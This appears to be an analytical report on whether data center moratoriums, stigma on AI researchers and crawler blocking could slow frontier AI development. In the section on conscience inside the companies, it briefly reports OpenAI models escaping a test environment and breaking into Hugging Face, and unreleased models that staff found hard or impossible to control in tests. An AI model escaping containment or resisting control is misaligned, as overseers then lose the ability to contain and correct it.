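Data centers were an issue in many of the races for governor in November 2026. In nine states, the sitting or incoming governor has ordered or pledged a halt to new data centers, according to Cleanview. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, which developers have announced but not begun to build. That is 41% of the national total, and more than half of it is in Texas.

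The promises differ in strength. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium on all new data centers until the state passes laws to protect Texans. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won in Georgia, wants a pause on all new data center construction. Ohio's Amy Acton supports a moratorium that would exempt developers who agree to use union labor, pay their full utility costs and supply their own energy. Her moratorium might barely slow developers who can afford those terms. Candidates who supported a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama.

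Another group of states has 18% of the pipeline. The winners there want to change tax breaks or other rules but have not backed a pause. Ending a sales tax exemption generally takes a vote of the legislature, so these changes may come slowly.

CNA counted 40 wins for opponents in 41 local contests. Cleanview, using unofficial returns soon after the vote, counted at least 36. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67% of voters supported a charter amendment aimed at a 1.4 GW campus that Meta had planned. They also removed the mayor and two other commissioners from office. Voters in Oregon, Ohio, limited data centers to 25 MW.

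These votes directly affected only 1.6 to 1.9 GW among projects with a reported size, or about 0.5% of the national pipeline. The recalls may have a wider effect, because a county commissioner who sees colleagues lose their jobs over a data center has a strong reason to vote against the next one, even where most residents have no firm view. Nobody has measured this effect yet, and it would be hard to separate from the general growth of opposition.

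### What a governor can and cannot halt

Governors have the most power over projects that still need a state permit. The agencies that issue air permits usually answer to the governor, who can slow them down or appoint new leaders. In the states where Cleanview expects pauses, 56.1 GW of planned capacity includes on-site gas power, and 45 GW of that is in Texas. Developers who chose gas to avoid waiting for the grid therefore depend more on the governor. Governors may also appoint the regulators who decide what data centers pay for electricity.

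Opponents have less power over construction already under way. Developers are building 56.7 GW of data centers nationwide, and the campaign promises were mostly about new projects. A developer with all its permits could probably continue through a pause. But Project Jupiter is still vulnerable, even though its buildings are nearly finished, because it began construction without securing a power supply.

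Some decisions belong to other officials. In Georgia, an elected commission sets the terms on which the main utility serves data centers, and Democrats won a three-to-two majority on it in the same election. In Ashville, Ohio, about 82% of voters rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX, but a state siting board will decide whether to allow the company's 800-megawatt gas plant. Federal law can also limit what states can do. A permitting law that President Trump signed in early December gives states nine months, instead of a year, to review how an interstate gas pipeline would affect water quality, according to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026).

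The newly elected governors had not taken office by early December, so they had not yet issued orders to carry out their promises. Most candidates said a pause would last only until their state had written new rules, which in many cases means waiting for legislatures to meet in 2027. Republicans kept both chambers in Ohio and hold the Texas Senate by 19 seats to 12, and they may refuse to pass the rules a Democratic governor wants. If a pause ends only when those rules pass, the deadlock would keep it in place.

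## Has opposition reduced the supply of computing power?

Opponents have blocked many data centers, but they have probably taken little computing power away from frontier AI developers so far. Most of the blocked projects were years from opening, and some would never have opened. By the fall of 2026, developers had about twice as much capacity under construction as a year earlier. The pauses that governors have promised for 2027 could reduce supply more, though mostly from 2028 onward.

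### From announcement to use

A data center has no chips for most of its development. The developer announces a site, secures land and power, and collects permits before construction begins. After construction, it connects the power, installs the chips, and uses them or rents them out. The whole process can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. Construction alone takes 18 to 24 months, according to Goldman's *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (2026).

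| Stage | US capacity, November 2026 | What opponents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | about 385 GW | Win a denial, ban or moratorium |
| Under construction | 58 GW | Sue, or contest permits the developer still lacks |
| Operating | 65 GW | Very little |

The lower two figures come from Cleanview (2026). Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* gives the capacity of that 41%, and the planned figure is calculated from it.

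Developers plan far more data center capacity than they will build, and a county that rejects a project with no power, customer or financing does not reduce the supply of compute. Developers often apply in several regions at once and then choose the best site, so one data center may appear in several states' plans. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a real estate professor at Columbia whom Goldman interviewed, put all US plans at 565 GW and expected developers to build 180 GW over the next decade. In Texas, requests to join the main grid reached 474 GW in August, about five times the state's record demand. The grid operator, ERCOT, then left 302 GW out of its first study of large users and put only 66 GW in the top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

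Even blocking a real project may not reduce the supply of compute much. As long as chips are scarcer than buildings, the chips meant for a blocked site can go to another one. The supply falls only if the chips arrive when no other building with power is ready for them.

Opponents sometimes defeat projects that were clearly real. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 200 data centers, and filed plans for four more buildings there. In October it dropped the plan and promised never to build data centers on the land, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. In July another established developer, QTS, abandoned a 2,100-acre project near the Manassas battlefield after protests and lawsuits, according to S&P Global (2026).

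The dollar totals are also growing. Heatmap Pro counted about $130 billion of cancellations after local opposition in the third quarter, twice Relae's count for the same months, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But like the other trackers' totals, it probably includes speculative projects.

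### Construction starts in 2026

Construction is a better guide to future compute than announcements, and Cleanview tracks it by satellite. Each month its analysts look at new images of data center campuses across the United States and record when each building's foundation is laid and its steel goes up. They don't count land that a developer has only cleared. Their records cover more than 1,300 buildings and go back to 2017.

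From July to September 2026, developers started buildings totaling 8.4 GW, down 28% from a record 11.7 GW in the spring. The drop came from starting fewer buildings, 65 instead of 96, rather than smaller ones. It was still the third-largest quarter on record. In October alone, developers started another 4.6 GW. Three very large buildings made up more than a third of that, including a 720-megawatt one for Anthropic in West Virginia. Had those three started a month earlier, the third-quarter drop would have been 14%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

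The dip coincided with growing opposition, but politics was probably not its main cause. Texas paused grid approvals only in August. *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (Houston Public Media, 2026) reports that the pause exempted sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power, and areas outside the main grid. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Governor Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21, nine days before the quarter ended. If opposition had been the main cause, October should have been weak too. It wasn't, but developers might have hurried to start before the election, so the October figures are not conclusive.

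Shortages of power equipment explain the dip at least as well as opposition does. Goldman cites a JPMorgan estimate that waits for one type of transformer had tripled. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several major makers of turbines and transformers have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. Electricians and welders are also scarce. A chip shortage is a weaker explanation, since developers install chips at the end of construction and the dip was in foundations. Some decline was also likely after a record spring.

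These causes overlap, because a developer who can't get power may spend longer seeking permits, which opponents can delay further. Goldman Sachs, another bank, considered construction permits a bigger hurdle than bans. CBRE, a real estate firm, found that capacity under construction fell slightly in 2025, and Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* attributes the delays to permits, zoning and power together. CBRE counted 6 GW under construction at the end of 2025, about a tenth of Cleanview's current figure, so it presumably covers a much narrower part of the market.

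### Are half of new data centers late?

In early 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30–50% of the data center capacity due worldwide that year would not open on time. It was tracking 777 large data centers announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but developers were building only 5 GW. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline thought the other 11 GW could still open that year, since construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, but only if developers sped up dramatically. A quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed a power source, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026).

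Sightline attributed project delays more to power, equipment and labor than to protest, although it expected state moratoriums to become a growing risk. It knew of only nine canceled projects, but some news outlets later reported the delayed projects as canceled.

Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed the claim in June. They said that Sightline had missed a large share of construction, since the two biggest builders alone had more than 5 GW under way in the United States. They also said that most of the projects counted as late had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One company had announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site. SemiAnalysis counts a project as serious once the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed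 by about 1% for the largest technology companies' own data centers and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and lease out.

SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and uses the article to advertise it, mocking rival forecasts as the work of chatbots. Outsiders can't check the model behind the forecast. The article predates New York's moratorium, the Texas pauses and the November elections.

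Both firms could be right, because Sightline compared construction with developers' announced dates, while SemiAnalysis compared its forecast with an earlier one that had already discounted those dates. Other evidence supports Sightline on the announced dates. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, found signs of delay at about 40% of sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Goldman Sachs expected only about half of the AI capacity scheduled through 2028 to open on time, compared with 72% of data center capacity in the past. Developers clearly miss their dates, but these figures don't measure how often opposition is the cause.

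SemiAnalysis addressed that question more directly in the fall by checking each moratorium against the projects in its area. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports its finding that local moratoriums had probably delayed about 1.5 GW and New York's another 0.8 GW, while SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open nationwide in 2027. A moratorium delays a data center only if it covers the site, applies to an approval the developer still needs and lasts long enough to matter. Michigan had 45 moratoriums that affected almost nothing. But a Pennsylvania township pushed local approval of a NorthPoint project into 2027 by adopting a moratorium just before the developer applied.

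This is the best evidence that opposition had reduced the supply of compute only slightly by October, but the count left out the Texas permit pause. Like the other counts, it also misses sites that developers avoided, and those losses would appear only after 2027.

### Ways around a pause

Developers can often avoid a moratorium by adding buildings to a campus they already own. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that some have discussed doing this to avoid fights at new locations. They don't have to search for land and sometimes don't need rezoning, so the delay may be little more than the construction time. Local moratoriums rarely prevent this kind of expansion because they don't revoke existing approvals. A statewide pause can prevent it if the new building needs another permit or a larger grid connection.

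Moving to a place with less opposition takes longer. A developer who starts again with new land may need several years, so the largest companies buy land in many places in advance. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that developers often withdraw a proposal before officials can vote it down, then submit it elsewhere. The cost of a failed site varies. Amazon can use most of its Loudoun land for housing and other development, but it agreed to give the county 25 acres, worth about $65 million, and $5 million in cash.

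The promised pauses leave many states open. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that about half of the expected capacity not yet started is in states with no new regulator or statewide pause, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana. Building in these states can still be expensive. Virginia will require large users to commit to a grid connection for 14 years and to post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. A rich company can afford this more easily than a speculative developer. Rystad thinks such rules, which have support in both parties, will have a more lasting effect than the pauses.

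On-site power lets a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection, which in some cities is seven to ten years. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted four data centers with on-site power, totaling 2 GW, that developers had built in 18 months. Most of that capacity was at xAI's sites near Memphis, where the company used dozens of mobile turbines. Large turbines now have the long waits described above, and suppliers of on-site power typically ask for a deposit of 10–15% of the price to hold a place in the queue.

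The new pauses would restrict on-site power the most. Rystad estimates that about half of the planned capacity in Texas would generate at least some of its own electricity. The state's grid pause in August exempted fully self-powered sites, but the permit pause in September stopped them too. Texas resumed issuing permits in mid-November, and as of November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium starting January 19. Most self-powered projects would probably not get an air permit in the two months before then.

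A frontier developer can also spread its work over several sites. Anthropic uses an Amazon campus in Indiana and has agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, and part of a second one there, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Serving customers and running small experiments don't require a single large site. Splitting one training run is harder because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, so distant sites need very fast links and training methods that tolerate delay. A building moratorium can limit the number of sites available, but it can't stop a company from combining those that already exist.

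### Why chips are hard to block

Local opponents have almost no power over the supply of AI chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes virtually all of the leading ones, including Nvidia's, and American voters have no say over its factories in Taiwan. An American county can block a data center, but the owner of the chips can ship them elsewhere.

Opposition to new factories would also take years to reduce the supply of chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years to build, and that a major upgrade of an existing one takes about two. If residents blocked a new factory in 2027, existing plants would keep producing, and the lost output would begin only in the early 2030s.

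The industry could pay for more factories. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculated that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could cover three years of TSMC's capital spending. Firms that make transformers and turbines are more cautious because past booms have hurt them and a new factory may need 10 to 30 years of demand to pay for itself.

Equipment makers' caution about expanding gives opponents some indirect influence. If data center cancellations convince a manufacturer that demand won't last, it may not expand, and then every builder waits longer. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) advises suppliers to check how many of their orders depend on projects without permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the danger is small because most canceled projects never ordered equipment, and a supplier with a queue of three or four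 years can sell a freed place to the next buyer. Their argument is convincing while the queues last, but the queues wouldn't protect suppliers from a long national halt.

### How much compute frontier developers use

Frontier developers can protect themselves from a shortage by outbidding other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20%. More than half went to smaller developers, recommendation systems such as the one behind Instagram's feed, and many other uses.

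Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and Anthropic and OpenAI use 20. Over a year the world total triples to 300 while the two companies quadruple theirs to 80. Both growth rates are roughly those of 2025. If opposition prevents a tenth of the new capacity, the total reaches only 280. The two companies can still have their 80 if they pay enough, which leaves everyone else with 200 instead of 220.

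Frontier developers would pay higher rents to take computing power from other users. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% during the year because supply was tight. Developers also can't keep expanding this way for long. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% of the world's compute grow a third faster than the total, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, a shortage of new data centers would slow them almost directly. A pause in data center construction in 2027 would therefore hurt frontier developers less than a pause of the same size in 2030.

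### When a pause would be felt

New computing capacity is growing so fast that a small loss would be hard to see. Epoch AI finds that the amount added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The capacity of the largest single data center has grown even faster, doubling every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

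This growth may slow even without opposition. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because larger projects require new buildings, then power plants and eventually chip factories. On that basis, it expected a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2035, about five years later than the trend suggested. If growth slows in 2028, the timing alone won't show that politics was responsible.

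A pause that begins in January 2027 should appear within months in Cleanview's count of construction starts, but it would take longer to affect the supply of compute. Construction takes 12 to 24 months, so buildings that the pause stops from starting in early 2027 would otherwise have opened between early 2028 and early 2029. Installing the chips takes another few weeks to about three months. During 2027, a pause would reduce supply mainly by denying power to finished buildings, such as any in Texas that ERCOT won't connect.

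Forecasters disagree about how large the effect would be. ABI Research expects the elections to slow new construction "sharply" from 2027 and thinks 276 GW of planned capacity is at risk. But it doesn't say how much of that capacity would otherwise have opened, and it expects much of the investment to move to other sites. Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders discussed lowering expectations for their 2027 buildout after the vote.

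Rystad's forecast is more useful because it gives the size of the delay and the assumptions behind it. It expects developers to add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030, and only 16% of the planned capacity it expects still needs approval. If Texas's new pause lasts until rules take effect in September 2027, about 3 GW would open at least three months late. If agencies then took six to eight months to issue approvals, instead of two, the figure would rise to about 7 GW. If the pauses lasted another year, more than 10 GW would be late, and the United States would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029, 4% less than the 177 GW otherwise expected. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030. It expects ordinary construction delays to have a larger effect, pushing almost a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

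## Could stigma cause a shortage of AI researchers?

Stigma has not caused a visible shortage of AI researchers so far. People have left frontier companies on moral grounds, but mostly because they feared the technology themselves. Evidence from the tobacco, gambling and weapons industries suggests that employers can usually fill stigmatized jobs by paying more. Stigma could also discourage students from entering the field, but this would not affect companies for years, and AI already does a growing share of their research.

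### How stigma would drive people out

Miller expected stigma to drive out the researchers who are most sensitive to social pressure. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, express a similar idea as a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

w − c − θm ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of effort, m is how immoral the job seems, θ is how much the worker minds doing immoral work, and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. Stigma raises m. The employer can respond by raising w, and the people who then take the job are mostly those with a low θ.

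Suppose an AI company pays a researcher $500,000 a year, and a cybersecurity firm would pay $300,000 for the same effort. The researcher leaves only if the stigma feels worse than losing $200,000 a year. If other fields paid about as well, as Miller assumed, a little shame would be enough to make the researcher leave. Researchers who live and work among others in the industry may barely notice what the public thinks of them.

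Frontier companies employ so few researchers that losing a few hundred could hurt, but having so few also means they can afford to pay each one a great deal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Compute made up an estimated 70% of Anthropic's spending that year, so a 15% raise for every employee would have increased its total costs by less than 5%.

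### What disliked industries pay

Schneider and colleagues estimated how much more Swiss workers earn in industries seen as immoral, and a 15% raise is close to the highest of their three estimates. They asked 177 students to rate how moral 20 industries were and compared the ratings with the wages of 32,638 workers, controlling for age, experience, managerial duties and other differences. Wages were 14.8% higher in an industry that students rated one standard deviation more immoral. For a second set of industries, the difference was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broader sample of the public. These are correlations, and an industry such as consumer credit may pay well for other reasons.

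The premium can be much larger for executives. Cass Business School's *The Compensation Premium in the "Sin Industries" of Tobacco, Alcohol and Gambling* reports that executives in those industries earn $331,300 a year more than those elsewhere.

Schneider and colleagues also created a labor market in a laboratory to separate the effect of morality from other influences on pay. Over 15 rounds, 240 participants bid for work as advisers. The job in some markets was to give honest advice, and in others to recommend an option that cost the client money and reduced a donation for treating children with malaria. An earlier game had shown which participants would lie for money.

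Almost everyone bid for the honest work. In the dishonest markets, participants who had lied in the game bid 91% of the time, and those who hadn't lied bid 62% of the time. About a fifth of those who hadn't lied never bid for the dishonest work, although they could ask for up to 50 francs a round and the honest job paid about 3. The dishonest job paid about 2.6 francs more than the honest one, and the simulated employers hired less labor for it because they had fixed limits on what they would pay.

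The best support for Miller in these results comes from the people who refuse at any price. But the experiment suggests that stigma causes a shortage mainly when employers can't or won't pay the premium, and frontier AI companies have had plenty of money to pay it. Tobacco companies warn shareholders that a bad image makes recruitment harder, yet they still find staff. Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, but the company, since renamed Meta, later made the offers that Altman described.

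Campaigners may also find this aversion hard to increase. Schneider, Schonger and Schurtenberger (2025), in *How malleable is the aversion to stigmatized work?*, found that people demanded substantially more pay to help market tobacco than to do a similar job without the stigma. Reading either the industry's arguments or its opponents' beforehand did not change how much they demanded. But most people settled their views of tobacco long ago, and their views of AI may be easier to change.

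### Nuclear engineering after the accidents

Three Mile Island, the accident in Klee's analogy, is one test of whether public fear drives students away. ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data* (2017) reports that the number of juniors and seniors in US nuclear engineering programs fell from about 2,160 in 1977 to 460 in 2000. But the decline began two years before the accident, and total enrollment, including graduate students, had peaked in 1975.

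The accident probably made the decline steeper. The number of master's degrees fell by about a third in 1979–80, and *The Status of U.S. Nuclear Engineering Education*, part of a 1990 National Academies review, concludes that bad publicity "apparently" led many prospective students to choose other careers. The review's introduction instead blames fewer reactor orders, slower growth in electricity demand, poor economics and a widespread belief among students that demand for nuclear engineers was falling. The enrollment figures can't show whether students stayed away because they were ashamed of the industry or because they feared unemployment.

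The effect of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster is even less clear. Undergraduate enrollment had fallen to 1,001 by 1991, according to The Scientist's *Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science*, but it had been falling for more than a decade. Some universities told the 1990 review that interest among new students had risen by as much as half in the previous two years. Enrollment later recovered completely, reaching 2,185 juniors and seniors in 2012, then fell to about 1,470 in 2022.

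Doctorates hardly declined, staying at about 100 a year throughout the 1980s, so the supply of new researchers held up much better than the supply of ordinary engineers. Training also takes a long time; the review estimated that a new student needed at least eight years to qualify as a professor. AI companies can hire people sooner than that, but a fall in enrollment would still take several years to affect them.

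Students may well avoid AI if AI jobs disappear, as they seem to have done with nuclear power, but the industry is now expanding. Concern about AI has risen sharply among Americans under 30, though a worried student may still want to work on AI.

### Conscience inside the companies

Employees who object to a project can make their company drop it even if few of them quit. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors.

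Some AI researchers have resigned over the dangers of their own work. By June 2025, Axios had counted at least ten people who left leading AI companies over such concerns, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025). More left in early 2026, and Axios' *AI+* (2026) described alarm among people working to make the models safe. If most of those who resign work on safety, their departures do little to slow the development of more capable models.

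Concern grew after July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One source told Axios that the incident had changed how AI companies thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). That month more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, an AI researcher, as saying that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. Marks thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would overtake them.

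By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to Axios. Its more than two dozen sources described tests in which the models had been difficult or even impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the companies could fix the problem, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Two dozen sources are enough to show serious dissent, but not what share of the staff agrees.

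These employees fear what they have seen the models do, and there is little evidence that they are responding to contempt from neighbors or relatives. Such fears can also keep people in their jobs, because someone who thinks the technology is dangerous may want to make it safer. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, because existing researchers moved into it and the company hired more people. When researchers switch to safety work, the development of new capabilities could slow even if no one resigns.

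Collective action could work faster than individual resignations. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had fired, and he returned within days. A company would struggle to ignore a similar threat over a training run. But OpenAI's employees wanted the company to continue, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Staff who wanted to stop training would have to agree on what to stop, and they might expect a competitor to keep training anyway.

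Hostility from outside has occasionally reached staff directly, as in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat against employees. Threats might frighten some people out of the field, but Miller expected violence to backfire because activists would lose their moral advantage. Ordinary stigma might drive more people out than threats would by making it easier to leave, for example if universities and other employers welcomed people who had quit AI companies on principle.

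### Immigration limits

Even without stigma, voters could reduce the supply of researchers through immigration law, because American AI companies employ many people from abroad. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, which employers use to bring in skilled workers. His stated aim was to protect American jobs. Fear of losing jobs to AI could increase support for such limits.

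A frontier company can easily pay a $100,000 visa fee to hire a leading researcher. The fee is a greater obstacle for universities and small companies, where many future researchers get their experience. A strict cap on visas, or a ban on students from China, would be harder to get around with money. Companies could still employ some of the same people in London or Toronto, but if others went to work for Chinese developers, the United States would lose them to its main competitor.

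Immigration limits would do the most damage if stigma also turned Americans away from AI research, because universities could not replace them with foreign students. In the 1980s, foreign nationals made up 45–50% of doctoral students in US nuclear engineering, which helps explain why the number of doctorates held steady as undergraduates left.

### Who would stay

Stigma may change who builds AGI more than when they build it, because the people who mind least are the most likely to stay. Schneider and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 354 participants. In the immoral version, the job involved spreading misinformation about gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. Computer-simulated workers took any position that people refused, so every position was filled. Whoever took the job could give up a little pay to reduce the amount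 moved.

A person who cared only about results should have wanted this job so they could limit the harm. Yet participants who had behaved honestly in the earlier game were about 21 percentage points less likely than the others to end up in the job. Conscientious researchers might similarly avoid a frontier company even if they could make its models safer by joining.

The people who replace them might be less careful. Across the experiment's moral and immoral jobs, honest participants gave up pay to do the better thing 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. But people in the immoral job limited the harm 17 percentage points more often than people in a comparable moral job increased the good. Schneider and colleagues suggest that higher wages made generosity easier, or that people wanted to make amends. This is a reason not to assume that a stigmatized company would be reckless,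 though a laboratory game about small donations is weak evidence about how people would handle a dangerous model.

### AI as a substitute for researchers

Developers increasingly give research tasks to AI agents, models that carry out work over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models.

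OpenAI acknowledges that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

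OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If the researchers are right, a team that lost 40% of its people but kept its agents would do about as well as a full team without agents, though worse than a full team with them. As long as agents need people to direct them, losing a researcher could hurt a company more than it used to, because each researcher now directs several agents.

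METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the effect on a whole company by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for about 11 weeks. In November it estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). On these figures, a staff shortage would have to cut Anthropic's rate of progress by almost half to return it to its earlier pace.

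That estimate is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. In informal polls, employees claimed that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants, so the company still needs its researchers.

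Miller's argument depends heavily on how long AI development will need human researchers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A student who turns away from the field this year would probably not have joined a frontier company by then anyway. If OpenAI comes close to its target, stigma could therefore slow the work only by persuading current researchers to leave.

Replacing people with AI would also make developers more dependent on compute. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A company that tried to replace lost researchers with agents would need more data centers, and opponents have found it easier to block data centers than to keep people from careers in AI.

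## Could training data be cut off?

Data owners who oppose AI can make training data more expensive, but they probably can't cut it off. A developer who has copied a text still has it after the owner objects, and most of the owners who sue want to be paid. A court could hurt developers more by banning training without the owner's consent. In 2025 a US judge refused to impose even a narrow ban of this kind that would have covered song lyrics.

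### What models learn from

| Data | Main use | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, books, articles and code | Pre-training | Authors, publishers, website owners and anyone who holds copies |
| Worked examples and ratings written by people | Post-training | The developer, who pays contractors for them |
| Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming | Post-training | The developer and specialist suppliers |
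| Records of how people use the models | Post-training | The developer and its users, within privacy law |

Outsiders have more power over web text than over other training data, and nearly all the disputes have been about it. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008. Contractors can refuse to write examples or rate answers, but a developer can usually find others by paying more.

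The supply of public text is also limited. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated it at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch expected developers to run out sometime between 2026 and 2032.

### Blocking crawlers

Website owners can ask AI companies not to collect their pages by listing the companies' crawlers, the programs that do the collecting, in a file called robots.txt. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, measured the first wave of these requests across 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training collections. According to the summary in *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), the share of all tokens restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost none in April 2023 to more than 5% in April 2024, and to more than a quarter for tokens from the most actively maintained domains.

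Later counts vary widely because they cover different sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million ordinary sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that only 0.7% of German sites and 3.8% of Czech ones opted out of AI training. But popular sites were 4 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest, and 31% of the German sites among the world's top 10,000 did so. The low overall rates therefore understate the loss to developers, who lose more when a newspaper opts out than when a plumber does.

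Hosting companies made this choice for many owners. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, began opting its customers out by default in August or September 2026, and its setting now accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Across the companies Lawenda studied, opt-outs that were on by default reached 60–95% of customers' sites, while those that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%. A backlash could spread much faster through a few hosting companies than through millions of separate decisions. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, announced that from September 15 it would by default block training crawlers on new customers' pages that carry advertising. Such blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so these counts exclude them.

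A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it, but in 2025 Cloudflare accused the search company Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around it. Google is especially hard to refuse because it uses one crawler for both search and AI, and its search engine supplies about 88% of the visitors that websites get from referrals, according to an estimate Chowdhury cites. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs, though courts disagree about whether a sentence in a site's terms counts as one.

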